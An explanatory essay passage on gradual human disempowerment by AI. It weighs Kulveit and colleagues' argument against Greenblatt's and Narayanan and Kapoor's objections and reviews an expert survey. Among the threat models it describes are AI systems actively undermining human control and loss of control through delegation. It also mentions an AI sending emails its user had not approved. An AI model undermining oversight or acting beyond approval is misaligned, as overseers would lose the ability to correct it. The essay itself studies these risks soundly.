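A ministry that lets AI make nearly every decision but keeps trained officials who could resume the work has a low H and perhaps a high Q. A ministry where people still make most decisions, but nobody is being trained to succeed them, may have a higher H and a lower Q. The argument about gradual disempowerment is mainly about Q. The right to change a decision raises Q only if people will be able to use that right when they need to.

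### Shorter versions of the argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes erosion of control as one of three ways AI could escape human control. In the other two, people release harmful AI agents, or AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Control erodes when people gradually yield decisions to automated systems that become indispensable. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same hard-to-reverse process, but the paper leaves out most of what they say about taxes, soldiers and culture.

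Their advice to governments also shows why the ratchet is hard to stop. They write that adopting AI weapons and carefully integrating AI into military command are "increasingly essential" for military strength. They call keeping meaningful human control over these command systems a "wicked problem", one with no final technical solution that needs constant adjustment. A state that followed this advice would first become dependent on the systems, then have to manage the loss of control for as long as it kept them.

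The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led for a group of governments, distinguished active from passive loss of control in its first edition in January 2025. In active loss of control, AI systems work to undermine human control. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to systems too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or stop overseeing systems because they trust them.

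The 2026 edition describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It discusses weakening human judgment separately, under risks to human autonomy. There it cites a study of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop, but it suggests that people can lose a skill within months of starting to use AI to help with it.

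Passive loss of control is narrower than gradual disempowerment. It happens because people don't examine what AI systems do, so better oversight would fix it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, officials could examine every decision and still serve citizens badly, because the government that employs them no longer depends on those citizens.

### Could people ask AI where events are heading?

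Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that people would foresee this. He assumes that developers have already made each AI system reliably serve the person it works for. People could then ask capable, honest AI advisers what a proposed way of running a company or government would lead to. If the advisers predicted that people would lose all power, people would choose something else.

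Like Drexler, Greenblatt relies on leaders' self-interest, so his argument needs no agreement between rivals. Shareholders gain nothing from a rich company that ignores them, so he expects them to vote to prevent that. He also thinks leaders are too shrewd to let an AI system run an organisation for its mission rather than for their own benefit. Institutions might deceive some people, but he thinks the most powerful people would probably ask for advice before that happened to them.

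Greenblatt is happy for an AI system to make decisions if it truly serves its owner and decides better than people would, because he cares about who ends up spending the profits rather than who makes the decisions. People could therefore delegate nearly all strategy and still make the value tradeoffs themselves.

Kulveit replied that this overestimates how free powerful people are even now. Chief executives and prime ministers partly serve the institutions they lead in return for money, status and some power, often without noticing. A prime minister whose adviser warns that the state is drifting away from its citizens still depends on a party and a civil service that may like things as they are. The adviser might be constrained too. Kulveit imagined one that confirms the danger and says that only massive reform of the government would help, but refuses to discuss how to destabilise the government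 because that would be illegal. He also doubted that today's AI systems are built to serve individual users, or that anyone is seriously trying to build such systems.

One of his co-authors explained the role of competition with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The first team wins, but its people are no longer in charge.

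Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable start but asked why both teams couldn't survive. The answer depends partly on how much keeping people in charge slows a team's growth. If the first team's resources grow by 10% a year and the second's by 9%, the second team will have 76% as much as the first after 30 years, which may be enough to defend itself. If the second team's resources grow by 5% a year, it will have about 25% as much, and its survival may depend on whether the first team respects laws and treaties.

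Greenblatt therefore has to assume that AI advisers will be honest and good at predicting slow social change, that someone with enough power will listen in time, and that acting on the advice won't be ruinously expensive. His conclusion is also fairly modest, because it allows for some people keeping power while most lose it. He accepts that a small group might use AI to seize power and considers this a serious danger.

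Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that institutions that keep people in charge will suffer severely in competition, and that leaders will hand over control even after a reliable adviser warns them that it will end badly for them. They must also assume that people won't find a way to stay in charge with little sacrifice, such as a law that binds every competitor equally.

Events at Anthropic in September 2026 are consistent with both views. Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and ten days later his company released a new model. Kulveit could say that even a chief executive who sees a danger cannot easily change his company's course. But Greenblatt had conceded that advice might not solve problems that need coordination, and Amodei was asking partly for coordination.

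### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that institutions will stop needing people soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society about as slowly as electricity did. Factories took roughly forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will also need decades to adapt to AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, even if the technology improves quickly.

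Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. People can control a system without checking everything it does, by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They expect this kind of work to make up a growing share of human jobs. Liability and regulation give companies reasons to control their systems well, and so does profit, because poorly controlled systems make too many costly mistakes. For example, California suspended the permits of the self-driving car company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business the next year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

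If they are right about human work, the argument for gradual disempowerment fails at its second step, because institutions would still need people to control the machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption. AI could stall after replacing many clerks and programmers but before replacing most of the people whose cooperation a government needs.

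The best reply is that slow change may only delay the problem. Kulveit and colleagues set no deadline for the loss of control, and people might find a decline over fifty years harder to notice than one over five. The profit motive also discourages only mistakes that cost the company money. If a company's AI managers reliably raised profits and obeyed the law but ignored what staff and neighbours wanted, the owners would still consider them well controlled. Regulation could protect the neighbours, but only while the state still responds to them, and whether it would keep doing so is part of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could increase inequality, concentrate power and weaken democracy, but they are more confident than Kulveit and colleagues that familiar policies can deal with these problems.

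Companies' statements don't settle whether people keep real control. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Palantir as calling AI "both most effective and most defensible" when it assists human decisions instead of replacing them. Palantir also makes Maven, and people approved the targets that Maven proposed in Iran. But a company can follow this principle while its customers give each decision very little thought. Salesforce illustrates the risk with a much smaller example, an AI system that sends emails a sales manager may not have approved.

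Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. As of late 2026, AI systems roughly match the best human forecasters but have no clear lead, so the prediction has narrowly held.

The evidence that companies are adopting AI slowly is mixed. More large companies are scaling up AI agents than a year ago, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits has hardly changed. Factories similarly bought electric motors long before they gained much from them. AI companies have changed much faster, judging by Anthropic's own estimate of how much of its research and development Claude now leads.

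OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Their expectation that people will do more of the work of controlling AI looks weaker, because Anthropic's monitoring system sends people so few of its agents' transcripts that the agents' work can grow enormously without much more human supervision. Maven's rapid spread counts less against them because they exclude military AI from their analysis, but that exclusion matters here, since armies face some of the strongest pressure to delegate. Nobody can yet check whether courts and regulators will preserve human control for decades.

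### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

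One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It listed feeling disempowered, being unable to shape a fulfilling life and losing mental abilities as possible results. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that organisations and governments added no new protections, and again assuming that they took practical, affordable steps.

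Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, so it scored at most 3.44, the fifth-highest score. Two of the top five, competition between AI developers or states and the concentration of power and wealth, are causes of gradual disempowerment.

| Risk | Average severity without new protections | Chance of catastrophe without new protections | Chance of catastrophe with practical steps |
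|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | At most 3.44 | At least 5% | At least 5% |

The 5% is a minimum that applied to all 24 risks, so the panel's figure for loss of human agency may be higher. The other estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 12.0% to 21.6% for competition and 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration of power. When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, loss of human agency was not among the five most popular choices, so at most 21.6% chose it.

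An average can hide wide disagreement. An expert who is certain that harm will be "substantial", the middle level, gives an average of 3, and so does one who thinks negligible and catastrophic harm are equally likely.

Experts also had different dangers in mind, as their written comments show. One gave a 10% chance of catastrophe without new protections and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment and the possibility that society's values would become fixed. Another gave a 10% chance of severe harm, mainly because heavy reliance on AI for emotional support has been linked to suicide. A third expected people to neglect the risk over the next five years, which might be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes. An average of such answers is a poor measure of how many experts accept Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

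The scale is also poorly suited to gradual loss of control. It defined catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine an attack reaching such thresholds than slow social change reaching them. The ratings also cover only the years up to 2030, so an expert who expected people to lose control over thirty years could reasonably have given a low score.

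The panel may have been unusually worried about AI. Only 163 of the 826 invited experts whom the team could track completed the survey, and people concerned about AI may have been more willing to take part. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

For most of the 24 risks, the experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and held developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators most responsible for protecting them. Societies also rely on manufacturers and regulators to keep aircraft and medicines safe, and this works when voters and customers can punish them for failing. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would gradually weaken the power of voters and customers to do so.
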